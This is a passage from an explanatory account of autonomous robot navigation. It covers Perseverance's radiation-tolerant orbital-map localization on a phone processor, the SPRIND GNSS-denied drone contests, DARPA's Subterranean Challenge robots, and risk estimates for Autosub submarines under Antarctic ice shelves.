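The 264 successes also do not rule out an occasional bad failure. If the stops were a random sample, a true failure rate of up to about 1.1% would be compatible with seeing no failures. But the stops all came from places the rover had already visited, so they were not a random sample of the ground ahead, and the rover has since left the crater. The team also used these panoramas while developing the method, which makes the test easier than one on new data.

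The light also helped, because HiRISE took its images in the mid-afternoon, about when the rover finishes driving, so shadows fall in similar directions. Light is a harder problem on the Moon. *Low Risk, High Reward* (Nash and Verma, 2024) adapted the method by choosing, from several orbital images, the one with the most similar Sun angle. On 95 panoramas from the Chinese rover Yutu-2, the average error was 0.85 m, with maps of 0.8 m per pixel. The paper also tested whether confidence measures could reveal that the software was searching in the wrong area, where it would still find a best-scoring position.

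The 264-stop test also covered only the matching. It could not show whether images would arrive intact at the computer processing them on Mars, or whether that computer would produce the same result twice.

### A fast processor without protection

Perseverance's main computers use a radiation-hardened processor, the RAD750, which runs at 133 MHz with 128 MB of memory. The matching program can use several times that much memory. It runs on the Helicopter Base Station, which once relayed Ingenuity's radio messages and contains a Snapdragon 801, a chip used in many phones of the mid-2010s. Maimone and colleagues say this chip is more than 20 times as fast as the main computers, while JPL says more than 100 times. A match takes a minute or two, but sending the images to the base station first takes about half an hour because they travel over a slow cable designed for helicopter messages.

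The drawback of the phone chip is that the base station's working memory cannot find or repair errors caused by radiation. A particle of radiation that hits a memory chip can flip a bit from 0 to 1 or back. The main computer stores extra bits that let it correct such errors. The helicopter team had traced at least four faults to flipped bits and accepted the risk for a technology demonstration. Verma and colleagues expected about 10 flips in 24 hours of continuous use when the Sun is most active. At that rate, about one half-hour session in five would contain a flip, often in a part of memory where it does no harm.

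The team therefore treated the base station as fast but unreliable. The base station computes the position twice, restarting in between to clear its memory. Each file is sent with a checksum, a short number calculated from the file's contents that almost certainly changes if any bit does. The hardened main computer accepts the answer only if the two runs agree, the files are intact, the confidence is high enough and the proposed correction is not too large. If a check fails, the rover keeps its odometry position and its larger uncertainty. It may then have to end a drive early and wait for Earth, as it did before.

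This arrangement resembles a runtime monitor, but comparing two runs only catches errors that differ between them. If the terrain resembles the wrong part of the map, both runs will produce the same wrong position. Only the confidence thresholds and the limit on the size of the correction guard against that.

### Testing in stages on another planet

JPL had one rover on Mars and no way to repair it, so the team could not try new software on a few vehicles first, as a company with a fleet of delivery drones can. Instead, the team added one risk at a time.

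The first trial, on 21 July 2023, tested only isolation. The team ran its software in a restricted area of the base station's operating system, where a crash could not spread to anything else. They had already tested this barrier with deliberately harmful programs, including ones that used up memory and erased files.

On 15 September 2023 the matching program ran on images from an earlier day. The rover sent the result to Earth without updating its own position estimate. The team spent more than 100 hours testing on JPL's full-size replica rover, which has nearly identical hardware but cannot reproduce Martian temperatures or radiation. The trial on Mars took 32 seconds, and the processor reached only 45 °C. Verma and colleagues took this as confirmation that radiation errors were infrequent, but 32 seconds of computing is little evidence for that.

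The next stage needed new commands on the main computer to send fresh images to the base station and read back the answer. The rover's designers had made it possible to replace the driving software without a full update, and the team expected to be ready in early 2024. Nash, Verma and colleagues report in *A Software-Based Approach to Radiation Mitigation for Planetary Missions* that the work was delayed because updating and retesting the system that prepares commands on Earth took nine months. The new software and maps were in use on Mars on 2 December 2024.

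Two weeks later the team ran the whole chain in shadow mode, with a new panorama from the rover. The run produced no position because the first image failed its checksum on the way to the base station, although all the files sent before it had arrived intact. When the team sent the same files between the replica rover's computers, they arrived without error. A random bit flip seemed the most likely cause.

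The repeat on 24 January 2025 seemed to confirm this. All the transfers worked, and both runs located the rover very accurately, but their answers differed by 1 mm. The rule required identical results, so the software rejected both.

A millimetre is far smaller than anything the map can resolve, and the team at first blamed another random bit flip in one of the images. They repeated the test to make sure the fault did not recur, but it did. The memory itself was failing, and six runs on Mars showed small, varying errors in the data, too many for chance hits to be a good explanation.

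### Finding the damaged bits

In this kind of memory, each bit is stored in a tiny capacitor, charged for a 1 and empty for a 0. The charge leaks away, so the chip rewrites every bit about 15 times a second. Years of radiation make some capacitors leak so fast that they lose their charge before the next rewrite. Engineers call these weak bits. Unlike a random flip, a weak bit can fail repeatedly in the same place, and a restart does not fix it.

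The team wrote a program that filled 1 GB of the base station's memory with known patterns and read them back immediately, after 5 seconds and after 30 seconds. On 18 June 2025 it found 2 faulty addresses in the immediate test and 14 after each delay, for a total of 15 different addresses. Every faulty bit read 0, as expected if charge was leaking. Two later tests found 20 and then 27 weak bits. JPL mentioned about 25 in its announcement, while Maimone and colleagues give a total of at least 46. They also saw more flips at higher temperatures, though Nash and colleagues point out that some errors had occurred when the processor was fairly cool. The damage also explained some previously unexplained faults from the helicopter mission.

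No one could replace the chip, so the team wrote a second program to isolate the faulty memory. It reserves a large amount of memory before the matching starts, finds the blocks that contain known weak bits and keeps them reserved so that no other program can use them. It also repeats the memory test and can detect new weak bits. The team can add to the list of bad blocks, which is an ordinary text file.

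The first trial, on 25 August 2025, worked in one of three attempts. In the successful run the program held 29 blocks, one of them newly discovered, and three memory tests afterwards found no errors. In the other two attempts the main computer received something unexpected from the base station and marked the base station "sick". This is the rover's standard response to a fault it has no specific programme for, and it blocks use of the device until someone on Earth clears the status. If this happened on a long drive out of contact, the rover could not relocalise for the rest of the drive. The team made the program claim less memory, among other changes, and the next three attempts all succeeded. In November the matching program ran on two days with no sign of corruption.

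Heat could cause the same "sick" status, because the software stops processing if the Snapdragon passes 90 °C. The team turned on a function that slows the processor as it warms up. The rover isn't moving while it finds its position, so a slower answer does little harm.

### From exact agreement to 10 centimetres

The quarantine could cover only known bad bits, and new ones kept appearing. Under the original rule, a single wrong bit in one run was enough to discard a good position. But most of the memory holds pixel brightness, and one wrong pixel barely moves the best match. Nash and colleagues found that the resulting change in position was typically less than 1 cm.

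The team therefore replaced exact agreement with a tolerance. The main computer now checks that the positions from the two runs are within 10 cm of each other, both horizontally and with height included, and that their stated uncertainties differ by no more than 10 cm. Operators can change each of these three limits separately. If a run produces no answer, the base station tries again.

The comparison had to run on the hardened main computer, since a computer with damaged memory should not check its own results. Changing the main computer's software normally takes months or years, so the team used a "hot patch", which changes the copy of the software running in working memory but not the stored copy. They wrote a small function that reads the two result files and calculates the differences, and attached it to an existing test command because adding a new command would have required another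 long update on the ground. Restarting the main computer removes the patch. This limits the harm a faulty patch could do, but someone has to load the patch again before the next use.

### In use

On 2 February 2026 Perseverance drove 159 m on its own and stopped at a place the team calls Mala Mala. JPL's *Mars Global Localization Pinpoints Perseverance’s Location* calls the site relatively featureless and shows the overhead view, with a blank patch where the back of the rover blocked the cameras. The first localization run failed because one of the images did not match its checksum. The software retried, and the next two runs gave identical answers. The main computer accepted the result, moved the rover's estimated position by 1.27 m and cut the uncertainty from 8.4 m to 1.5 m. According to Maimone and colleagues, this was the first time that an unhardened processor had contributed to a safety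 assessment on board a NASA Mars rover.

The second use, on 16 February, followed a 36 m drive that people had planned in detail. Two runs agreed at the first attempt and shifted the rover's estimated position by 35 cm.

Both corrections were about 1% of the distance driven, while the software assumes an error of 5%. Two short drives can't establish the true rate of drift, but they are consistent with the rover having stopped more because of how far off its position might be than because of how far off it was. JPL gives the new system's accuracy as about 25 cm, which was the most common error in the 264-stop test with the sharpest maps. The map on board in February had 50 cm pixels, and Nash and colleagues reported an average error of 0.48 m for that resolution in *Censible*. Both errors are much smaller than the tens of metres that used to accumulate.

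The team built the system for journeys of several days through narrow gaps with no help from Earth, and neither February drive was of that kind. By the autumn it had become part of how the rover drives. Verma (2026), in *Tracks Along the Longest Drive on Another World*, lists it among the new driving capabilities in a post about the record for distance driven on another world, which Perseverance broke on 11 October at 45.22 km. Universe Today's *The Perseverance Rover Reaches Another Milestone* quotes Mark Maimone, deputy chief of the rover's robotic operations team, as saying that the newest software also checks the rover's position against orbital maps in the middle of a drive. Neither account gives the number of position fixes since February, or how many the main computer has rejected. The record is weak evidence of a benefit, because the rover had covered most of the distance before it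 could find its own position. Its longest single-day drive, 411.7 m in June 2025, also came before then.

### What the looser test lets through

The new rule loses very little precision. A disagreement of 10 cm is less than half a pixel of the sharpest map and one-fifteenth of the uncertainty that remained after the first successful use. The rule lets the rover keep using a processor whose memory is slowly getting worse, and no other computer on board could easily do the work.

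It also still catches gross errors well. If damaged memory sent each of two runs to a random position within the 30 m search radius, the chance that they would land within 10 cm of each other would be about 1 in 90,000. Allowing retries raises this very low risk somewhat, because each extra run is another chance for two wrong answers to agree.

That calculation assumes that the two runs go wrong independently. But a weak bit in memory that both runs use for the same purpose can push both answers in the same direction, causing a common-cause failure. Requiring exact agreement would not have caught this either, since two runs with the same error can give identical answers. The quarantine is a better defence because it removes the shared cause.

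A wrong position that passed every check could do more harm than no position. The software would reduce its uncertainty around the wrong place and shrink the "keep out" zones accordingly. AutoNav would still detect rocks and steep ground with its cameras, but the zones that blocked the rover in March 2022 marked very sandy areas, and sand can look harmless. In 2024 even the team mistook a sandy slope for easy ground, and the rover's wheels slipped so badly that many drives ended early.

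The tolerance has hardly mattered so far. In both February runs the accepted answers were identical, so they would probably have passed the old comparison too. The first day's run succeeded because of the retry.

The old rule was so strict that it also worked as a test of the memory, and the 1 mm difference of January 2025 led the team to the weak bits. Under the 10 cm rule, the rover would have accepted that answer, and the damage might have gone unnoticed for much longer. The team still has a way to detect such damage, because the quarantine program repeats its memory test as part of every normal localisation.

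## Two field contests: flying without satellites and searching beyond radio range

Most of the evidence on Ingenuity and Perseverance comes from the organisation that built and ran them. Field contests offer a check on such evidence because the organiser sets the conditions, the teams get little time on site to adapt, and everyone present sees the failures. Several teams also attempt the same task on the same course, which helps to distinguish a hard problem from one team's mistake. Timothy Chung of DARPA, the US defence research agency that ran a contest for underground robots, told Communications of the ACM that people would learn from the contest's final for years as they came to understand the mistakes.

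Contests also have weaknesses as evidence. A team often gets only one scored run, so one faulty part can decide its ranking, and winners tend to publish more than losers.

### Nine kilometres without satellites

In September 2024, nine teams brought drones to the Erding air base in Bavaria for a contest in fully autonomous flight. SPRIND (also written SPRIN-D), Germany's federal agency for breakthrough innovation, organised it. SPRIND's *Pioneers of the Sky* (2024) describes a 9 km course through built-up areas, fields and woods, with 27 waypoints and a package to pick up at the last one.

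The winning team's paper, *Kilometer-Scale GNSS-Denied UAV Navigation via Heightmap Gradients*, gives the rules. A drone had to weigh less than 25 kg, stay below 25 m and use no satellite positioning. It also had to avoid trees, buildings and curtains of water from a fire engine. A red flag on a 1 m pole marked each waypoint. Half an hour before the final mission, the teams received a paper map that showed the waypoints to within about 20 m. They knew the area in advance and could use public map data, but they could not make scouting flights or carry out their own detailed surveys. Each team had two practice slots of two hours each, then two hours on the last day to reach as many waypoints as possible.

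The height limit made the task much harder. A drone at high altitude can compare its camera images with satellite photographs, but one below 25 m sees walls and the sides of trees. Some teams tried satellite photographs anyway and found them very unreliable.

Only three of the nine teams flew more than 100 m autonomously. Most of the others failed at an earlier step because they could not get reliable odometry on board. Two of the three drifted badly and reached at most two waypoints each. These counts come from the winners, a group at the Czech Technical University in Prague that competed as Fly4Future. SPRIND's *Pioneers of the Skies* (2024), the official press release, mentions malfunctions and crashes but gives no distances.

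### How the winning drone found its position

The Prague drone carried a laser scanner, two cameras, motion sensors, a compass and a small general-purpose computer with no separate graphics processor. It tracked its movement with visual-inertial odometry. In simulation, the team had tried two well-known programs that build a map as they go, but both worked much worse beyond a kilometre because they needed more memory and computing as the area covered grew. The team therefore kept simple odometry and removed its drift by relocalising the drone against a height map.

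The Bavarian survey office publishes laser scans of the land. The team converted these into a grid of 1 m cells, each holding the height above ground of the tallest thing in it. In flight, the drone's software worked through these steps:

1. It built a similar grid from the drone's own laser scans, covering a square 30 to 60 m wide.
2. It turned the grid to face north, using the compass.
3. It marked the places where the height changed by more than 5 m, such as the wall of a house or the edge of a wood, and ignored everything else.
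4. It laid these edges over the edges in the public map at each possible position and scored the fit.

Edges are more reliable than heights because the drone's altitude was uncertain. If the altitude estimate is 3 m too high, a 10 m house appears to be 13 m tall and the lawn beside it 3 m, but the height difference between them is still 10 m. The 5 m threshold also removes cars, fences and bushes, which may not have been there when the survey aircraft passed over.

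The score for a position (x, y) is:

R(x, y) = Σ (T − T̄) × (I − Ī)

Here *T* is 1 for an edge cell in the drone's grid and 0 for any other cell, *I* is the same for the patch of public map underneath, and the bars mark averages. Because every cell is 1 or 0, the sum equals the number of edge cells that coincide minus the number expected to coincide by chance. Suppose both grids have 180 edge cells out of 3,600. By chance, 9 would coincide, so a position where 120 coincide scores 111 and one where 20 coincide scores 11. Just after take-off the drone has seen only part of its surroundings, which lowers the scores, but the right position still tends to score highest. The team found that this formula worked better than the alternatives when the drone had only a partial view.

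Even so, a row of similar houses can produce several good fits. Perseverance's software picks the single best match, but the drone used a *particle filter*, which keeps many guesses at once. Each guess, or particle, is one possible position. The filter works in a cycle:

1. It shifts every particle by the movement that odometry has measured.
2. After 10 m of flight, it gives each particle a weight according to the match score at that position.
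3. It draws a new set of particles at random. A particle with a high weight is likely to be drawn several times, and one with a low weight may disappear.
4. It moves each new particle slightly at random, to allow for errors in the odometry.

Suppose half the particles are at the right house, with a score of 0.6 each, and half are at a similar house 80 m away, with a score of 0.4 each. If the scores stay the same, on average 60% of the particles are at the right house after one round and 88% after five. In practice the wrong group usually shrinks faster, because the drone's movement carries those particles over ground that fits less and less well.

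A Kalman filter such as Ingenuity's stores one best estimate and the spread around it, so it cannot properly represent "either here or 80 m away". Averaging all the particles could similarly put the estimated position halfway between the two houses. The Prague software instead sorts the particles into clusters and uses the centre of the largest.

The match only set the direction of the next waypoint. The control system used odometry to keep the drone steady, so a wrong match could send the drone the wrong way but would not make it oscillate as Ingenuity did on Flight 6.

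### Vibration, a bad compass and a slow detector

The drone's odometry depended on damping vibration from the motors and propellers, which corrupts motion sensor readings. The team mounted the sensors and the odometry camera together on the battery case and separated the case from the frame with flexible 3D-printed blocks. The battery's weight damped the vibration further. When this damping failed, drift rose sharply.

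The compass was a weak point in the design. Near buildings and reinforced concrete, its reading slowly drifted by up to 30 degrees. An error that large puts the odometry position about 50 m off after 100 m of flight. It also rotates the height grid, so a wall 30 m from the drone appears about 15 m from its true place. A bad compass is therefore a common-cause failure, because it damages both the odometry and the map match that should correct it. According to the paper, the matching could still correct the heading if there were enough distinctive objects nearby. A concrete runway, however, disturbs the compass and has very few tall objects around it.

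Engineers wrote almost all of this software by hand. The only onboard neural network the paper describes was the flag detector, which ran when the drone came within 15 m of a waypoint's expected position. If the detector found nothing, the drone flew a square search pattern and then went on to the next waypoint.

The team first trained a larger detector on simulated images and used it to help label real ones, but it took about 300 milliseconds per image. They then trained a smaller version on both kinds of image, which took about 100 milliseconds. They wanted to reduce the load on the processor, which also had to run the odometry, the obstacle map and the route planning. The longer delay itself would have done little harm, because at its usual speed of about 1.5 m/s the drone moves only 45 cm in 300 milliseconds. During the contest flights the drone found 11 of the 13 flags it looked for.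 The paper does not report how many the larger detector would have found.

Before the contest, the team rehearsed in a simulated copy of the air base, with terrain, buildings and woods generated from public data. The simulation was useful for testing the software on the right kind of landscape, but it was a poor way to check whether the public data were out of date, because it would have the same mistakes as the map.

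### Eight flights

The table lists six flights at Erding and two test flights elsewhere (60 and 61). Errors are root-mean-square values, a kind of average that gives large errors extra weight.

| Flight | Terrain | Length | Odometry error | Error after correction | Flags found | Reason for ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | Forest, open field | 830 m | 8 m | 5 m | – | Test finished |
| 61 | Forest, open field | 495 m | 36 m | 13 m | – | Test finished |
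| 205 | Urban | 939 m | 31 m | 10 m | 1 of 1 | Test finished |
| 206 | Urban | 1,023 m | 27 m | 6 m | 2 of 2 | Software fault |
| 208 | Urban, open field | 872 m | 14 m | 11 m | 1 of 1 | Low battery |
| 232 | Forest | 1,256 m | 53 m | 7 m | 1 of 2 | Failsafe after hardware fault |
| 239 | Forest | 1,371 m | 8 m | 9 m | 4 of 4 | Low battery |
| 242 | Urban, open field | 939 m | 9 m | 11 m | 2 of 3 | Low battery |

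The largest gain came on Flight 232, where the correction cut the error from 53 m to 7 m. On Flights 239 and 242, the corrected position was slightly worse than plain odometry. The method's own error is usually between 5 and 13 m, so it can greatly reduce large odometry errors but can add little when odometry is already accurate to 8 or 9 m. The correction is still worth having because nobody knows before a flight how accurate the odometry will be.

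These numbers are only as reliable as the team's knowledge of the drone's true position. On the two test flights, the team could compare its estimates with satellite positioning. For Flight 61, it deliberately started the localisation about 32 m from the true position, and the error fell to about 4 m by the end, after the drone had seen some trees. Satellite positioning was forbidden at Erding, so the team reconstructed each path by hand, adjusting the odometry track wherever the recordings showed a recognisable place. This fixed the position to within 5 m, so differences of 1 or 2 m between the two methods are not meaningful, but an improvement of 46 m is far too large to come from the reconstruction. The flags provide a check independent of the reconstruction, because the organiser placed them and the drone had to get close to see them. The paper also gives Flights 205 and 242 the same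 length and duration, which may be a copying error.

Only one of the three flights longer than a kilometre in the team's table ended with a low battery, although the team writes that batteries consistently ended such flights. A software fault stopped Flight 206 and a hardware fault stopped Flight 232. The team also writes that drift did not end these flights, and the table lists no such case. The paper mentions a faulty Wi-Fi card that restarted the on-board computer in mid-flight, on a drone designed to fly without communication.

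The batteries ran low partly because limited computing power slowed the drone. Flight 239 averaged 1.4 m/s, and at that pace the full 9 km would take 107 minutes and about seven batteries. The paper explains that the small obstacle map limited the drone's speed, and that the size of the height grid in turn depended on computing power. A faster computer might have extended the range as much as a larger battery would have.

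### Searching underground

Three years earlier, DARPA's Subterranean Challenge had tested robots that lost their radio link as well as satellite positioning. *Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* (Tranzatto, Dharmadhikari and colleagues, 2022) describes the final, held in September 2021 in a large cavern in Louisville, Kentucky. Eight teams each had 60 minutes to search a course of tunnels, caves and rooms for 40 objects, including mannequins, backpacks, phones and pockets of gas. A team scored a point for each object it identified correctly and located to within 5 m.

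Only one person per team, the supervisor, could communicate with the robots. Reports had to reach the base before time ran out, so anything a robot found beyond radio range earned no points until the report arrived. CERBERUS, an international team led by universities, and the Australian team CSIRO Data61 both scored 23 points. CERBERUS won because it had scored its last point earlier. The other teams scored 18, 17, 13, 7, 2 and 2. The Czech Technical University was part of the team that scored 7, and the mapping and planning software on the university's 2024 drone grew from that work.

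The teams laid chains of relays to extend radio coverage. CERBERUS used a wheeled rover, parked where the routes divided and connected to the base by a fibre-optic cable up to 300 m long. Two of its four walking robots also carried four small relays each. The supervisor dropped only three of these eight, partly because the robots worked well on their own and partly because he was too busy to decide where to put them. CSIRO had written software to drop relays automatically but did not use it because a relay could have blocked a narrow tunnel (Kottege, Williams and colleagues, 2023, *Heterogeneous robot teams with unified perception and autonomy*).

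A robot searching beyond radio range needs a rule for when to come back. CERBERUS's supervisor gave each robot between 5 and 13 minutes to explore before it returned with its findings. The return could take as long as the trip out, so a robot might be out of contact for up to 26 minutes of a 60-minute contest. If the supervisor set no time, a robot that lost contact retraced its path until it had a signal again.

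Robots from the third-placed team, MARBLE, turned back once they had three unreported objects, or after five minutes of exploring with at least one, according to *Flexible Supervised Autonomy for Exploration in Subterranean Environments* (2023). A robot with nothing to report could keep going, and if a robot broke down, only a few finds would be lost. By default, an object counted as unreported until its picture had also reached the base, so a slow connection could delay a robot.

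CSIRO's robots divided the work through a kind of auction. Each robot listed unexplored places and calculated how much each was worth to it, with the value falling as travel time increased. If a task loses 1% of its value every second, for example, it is worth 55% to a robot that can finish it in 60 seconds and 30% to one that needs 120. The robot with the higher value takes the task. Two robots deep underground could hold this auction even when neither could reach the base. Reporting back was also auctioned, so if one robot already held another's data and could return sooner, it could make the trip for both.

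### What stopped the robots

CERBERUS used machine learning for some of its hardest tasks. A controller trained in simulation by reinforcement learning moved the robots' legs, and other neural networks detected objects and judged where the robots could safely step. None of the four walking robots fell in the final, and the most serious failure came from a hand-written recovery routine.

Without telling the teams, DARPA had added obstacles that moved during the run. One blocked a CERBERUS robot in the tunnel section. A monitoring program detected that the robot was making no progress and started a routine to make it retrace its path, but the obstacle blocked that way too. Only the supervisor could cancel the routine, and there was no radio contact at that spot, so the robot stayed there for the rest of the run. A second CERBERUS robot got stuck similarly behind an obstacle but was within radio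 range, so the supervisor cancelled the routine and sent the robot to explore elsewhere.

The two cases are unusually easy to compare because the main difference between them was the radio link. The robots had been built to work beyond radio range, yet they needed a radio link to get out of this trap. Tranzatto and colleagues list field tests totalling 86 days in mines, caves, bunkers and similar places, and they acknowledge that they had not designed the return functions for moving obstacles. A time limit on retracing, followed by a search for another route, would have removed the need for the supervisor.

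Kottege and colleagues had considered the same problem. When a CSIRO robot failed to get through a connection on its map, its software normally deleted that connection. But if a robot had used the connection before, the software kept it and gave it a high penalty, because wrongly deleting the way home could strand a robot with its data. The robots then preferred other routes, and explored for new ones after further failures. This worked, though it sometimes took a while.

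MARBLE lost two of its four robots in the last 25 minutes. One failed because of a hardware fault, which the team concluded would have been less likely if the computer had been better protected from vibration. The other slipped on wet-looking rock and fell. The sudden movement disrupted its position estimate, which added a long, nonexistent corridor to the map. The robot had no routine for standing up or resetting its position.

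Late data caused a smaller problem. One CERBERUS robot took up to half a second to start following a newly planned path. As it approached a scaffolding pole, the planned path switched from one side of the pole to the other and back, and the robot ended up against the pole, too close for its sensors to detect it. The pole was missing from the robot's map, so the robot kept trying to walk through it for about 20 seconds.

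The human supervisor was also a bottleneck. CERBERUS had set its gas sensors to react at half the concentration DARPA had specified, and one robot sent 30 gas reports in five minutes. The supervisor had to review them while directing the other robots, and the team scored no points between minutes 15 and 33. According to Kottege and colleagues' summary of DARPA's own analysis, the supervisor was both essential to the mission and its weak link.

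The supervisor was essential to MARBLE's results. Its robots came near 25 of the 40 objects, and the team scored 18. Of the other seven, one was reported more than 5 m from its true position, the overworked supervisor missed three, and three were in places from which the robots could not report. But the supervisor also spotted five of the 18 in the robots' camera images after the on-board detector had failed to report them. He also steered one robot by hand through fog for ten minutes, which led to six points. Radio conditions were better than the team had expected, so its third place is weaker evidence of how the robots would have done alone.

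### Results from 2025 and 2026

SPRIND started a second contest in July 2025, in which drones again had to fly without satellite positioning or human control. SPRIND's *Fully Autonomous Flight 2.0* invited teams to try other sources of position, including ultra-wideband radio and the Earth's magnetic field. Thirteen teams flew at Erding in January 2026, and SPRIND's *When Drones Decide on Their Own* (2026) reports that seven completed the missions and advanced to the next stage. That looks much better than three of nine drones passing 100 m, but the tasks were different and SPRIND gives no distances.

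SPRIND's *Decisions from the Air* (2026) describes two missions in the August 2026 final, both of which required more than reaching points on a map. In the first, the drone had to deliver a package to a place described in words, such as house number 14, in front of the red bicycle. In the second, it had to find a person in a blue shirt in a wood and, in the harder version, follow them as they tried to get away. The winning team, HERMES from the University of Klagenfurt in Austria, kept track of a person who hid, set off smoke flares and opened an umbrella. SPRIND publishes no success rates, so it is hard to know how often the seven drones succeeded.

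Other contests each test one ability. At a drone race in Abu Dhabi in January 2026, every team flew the same aircraft with one camera and one set of motion sensors. robo4you's *A2RL 2026 Season 2*, an account by one of the teams, notes that the teams therefore competed only on software. A 2026 event in Berlin tested coordination, which CSIRO's robots had needed underground. Drones' *„Capture the Flag“ with UAS swarms* reports that two swarms there had to respond to each other without direct outside control.

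At an earlier contest in Huntsville, Alabama, a Klagenfurt student team's drone switched to GPS when its camera-based position estimate failed and continued on its own, the University of Klagenfurt reports. This fallback works only where satellite signals are available and correct.

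## Robot submarines under Antarctic ice: estimating the chance of loss

A submarine that fails far under an Antarctic ice shelf is much harder to recover than the drones at Erding, which could land, or the robots in Louisville, which someone could walk in and collect after the final. An ice shelf is the floating edge of an ice sheet. *Eliciting Expert Judgement for the Probability of AUV Loss*, by Griffiths and Trembanis, gives its typical thickness as 180 m where it meets the open sea. In open water, a vehicle in trouble can rise to the surface or settle on the seabed and report its position. Under an ice shelf, rising only presses it against the ice. A tethered robot might reach it within a few hundred metres of the edge. Further in, the only option is to drill through the ice with hot water, which is very expensive and works only if someone knows exactly where the vehicle is.

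In open water, surfacing is a good last resort because a simple device can trigger it. ABE, an American research submarine, carried a timer with its own batteries that dropped the vehicle's weights about an hour after the planned end of a mission. The team still lost ABE off Chile in 2010, as team member Stanway recounts. Under an ice shelf, no such device can bring a vehicle back, so the vehicle has to keep its propulsion, steering and navigation working until it reaches open water.

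When Griffiths and Trembanis wrote their paper in 2007, only two robot submarines had been sent under an ice shelf. One disappeared on its first mission there and the other on its second. Three missions, with two losses, are far too few for an owner to predict whether the next vehicle will come back.

### Finding the way out

The second of those vehicles was Autosub2, which belonged to Britain's National Oceanography Centre in Southampton. Its successor, Autosub3, was 6.7 m long, weighed 3.6 tonnes and ran on 5,000 alkaline D cells. *Autonomous underwater vehicle exploration of the ocean cavity* (Jenkins, Dutrieux and colleagues, 2012) describes how Autosub3 navigated. It took satellite fixes at the surface. Below the ice, it combined motion sensors with instruments that bounced sound off the seabed or the underside of the ice and used the change in the echo's pitch to measure the vehicle's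 speed over that surface. As with all odometry, the resulting position estimate drifts.

The method works only while the seabed or the ice is within range. *Swirls and scoops*, a set of slides by Wåhlin, Alley and colleagues, the Swedish team behind a later vehicle, gives the rule for planning such a mission, which is to stay near one or the other as much as possible. Out of range of both, the vehicle can measure its speed through the water but not the water's own movement. The team measured currents of up to 25 cm/s under the Dotson ice shelf, enough to carry a vehicle 900 m off course in an hour. The ice moves too, but tracking it adds only a tiny error, since even Pine Island Glacier flows only about 4 km a year, or half a metre an hour.

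Autosub3 made few decisions of its own, and the published accounts mention no learned component. It followed a human-written script of waypoints and heights to hold above the seabed, usually 100 or 200 m. It turned back when it reached a set point, when the gap between seabed and ice became too small, or when it had to avoid a collision. It then had to find a rendezvous point in open water by dead reckoning, sometimes after more than 24 hours.

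### Autosub2: a known position and no wreck to examine

On 16 February 2005, Autosub2 became trapped under 250 m of ice, about 15 km inside the Fimbulisen ice shelf. The team knew its precise position from its acoustic beacon, according to the National Oceanography Centre's *The Story of Autosub*, but had no way to recover the submarine.

Ingenuity's investigators had flight data and photographs of the broken blades, but the Autosub2 inquiry could not examine the vehicle and could only judge how likely various causes were. *Report of the inquiry into the loss of Autosub2 under the Fimbulisen* (Strutt, 2006) concluded that a technical failure had caused the loss, and that an abort command and a loss of power were equally likely explanations. It put the chance that the fault went back to manufacture or assembly at 52%, to maintenance at 25% and to design at 14%. These percentages are the agreed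 opinion of experts who met as a group, and Griffiths and Trembanis warn that such groups can talk themselves into a shared view.

The abort command on Autosub vehicles is a safety feature that sends the vehicle to the surface. This is sensible in the North Sea, but under an ice shelf, an abort triggered by a minor electrical fault can cause the loss of the vehicle.

The board advised more care with connectors and cable harnesses. It also criticised the centre for having no formal procedure for assessing reliability or technical risk, which it called a major management weakness. The centre already planned to send Autosub3 under another ice shelf, so it needed such a procedure soon.

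### Eight experts and 63 faults

Under the new procedure, the centre's director set an acceptable chance of losing the vehicle, and the technical team estimated the actual chance. If the estimate was higher, the team had to reduce the risk or drop some of the missions.

Autosub3 had never been under ice, but it had a detailed record of faults from trials in open water. In *Risk Analysis for Autonomous Underwater Vehicle Operations in Extreme Environments* (Brito, Griffiths and Challenor, 2010), eight outside experts judged 63 of these faults and incidents. For each one, they estimated the chance of losing the vehicle if it occurred, separately for open water, coastal water, sea ice and shelf ice, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

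Griffiths and Trembanis gave the experts a worked example from 1999, when a software fault kept an earlier Autosub going round a small oval at its operating depth. The ship found it easily by listening for its acoustic beacon. In the example, the chance of loss was 0.001 in open water and 0.7 under shelf ice. The under-ice figure was below 1 only because the fault took at least seven hours to appear, and a short mission might be over by then.

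The eight experts' estimates of the chance of loss, averaged over all the faults, were about 2% in open water and 26% under shelf ice. One of the most dangerous faults was a recovery line that came loose and jammed the propeller. In open water, someone can launch a small boat and deal with it, but a boat can't reach a submarine under shelf ice.

The team combined the answers using a weighted average, with more weight for more confident answers. If one expert says 0.7 with a confidence of 4 and another says 0.1 with a confidence of 2, the result is (4 × 0.7 + 2 × 0.1) / 6, or 0.5.

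### From faults to a survival curve

The team then used these judgements to estimate the chance of surviving a mission of a given length. They adapted the *Kaplan–Meier estimator*, a 1958 method widely used in medicine. Suppose doctors follow ten patients and one dies in the first month. The estimated chance of surviving that month is 9/10. If two patients then leave the study, seven remain, and a death in the second month multiplies the estimate by 6/7. Patients who leave still count for as long as the doctors observed them.

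For a submarine, distance takes the place of time. But Autosub3 had come back from every mission, so the ordinary method would give a 100% chance of survival at any distance. The team therefore counted each fault as a fraction of a death, equal to the experts' chance of loss. Brito and Griffiths, in *Results of Expert Judgments on the Faults and Risks with Autosub3*, give the formula:

S(r) = Π [1 − (1/nᵢ) × P(eᵢ)], for all faults with rᵢ < r

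*S(r)* is the chance of surviving to distance *r*, Π means the terms are multiplied together, and *P(eᵢ)* is the judged chance of loss from fault *i*. The paper calls *nᵢ* the fault index, which corresponds to the number of patients still under observation.

Here is an example with invented numbers, in which a vehicle has made five runs with at most one fault on each.

| Length of run | Judged chance of loss from the fault | Runs at least this long | Multiply by | Chance of survival beyond this distance |
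|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 km | 0.5 | 5 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 20 km | No fault | 4 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 40 km | 0.3 | 3 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| 60 km | 0.1 | 2 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| 100 km | No fault | 1 | 1 | 0.77 |

The vehicle would have a 77% chance of surviving a 100 km run and a 59% chance of surviving two such runs.

The fault record contains only faults that Autosub3 survived, since a fault that destroys a vehicle usually leaves no log. It also could not include a collision with the underside of an ice shelf, because the trials took place in open water.

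### Pine Island Glacier, 2009

The scientists wanted to know how warm water reaches and melts Pine Island Glacier in West Antarctica. They proposed a full set of missions and a smaller one, each with and without sea ice in front of the glacier. The table compares the director's limits with the first estimates.

| Missions | Distance under the ice shelf | Acceptable chance of loss | Estimate from optimistic experts | Estimate from pessimistic experts |
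|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller set, no sea ice | 180 km | 10% | 26% | 56% |
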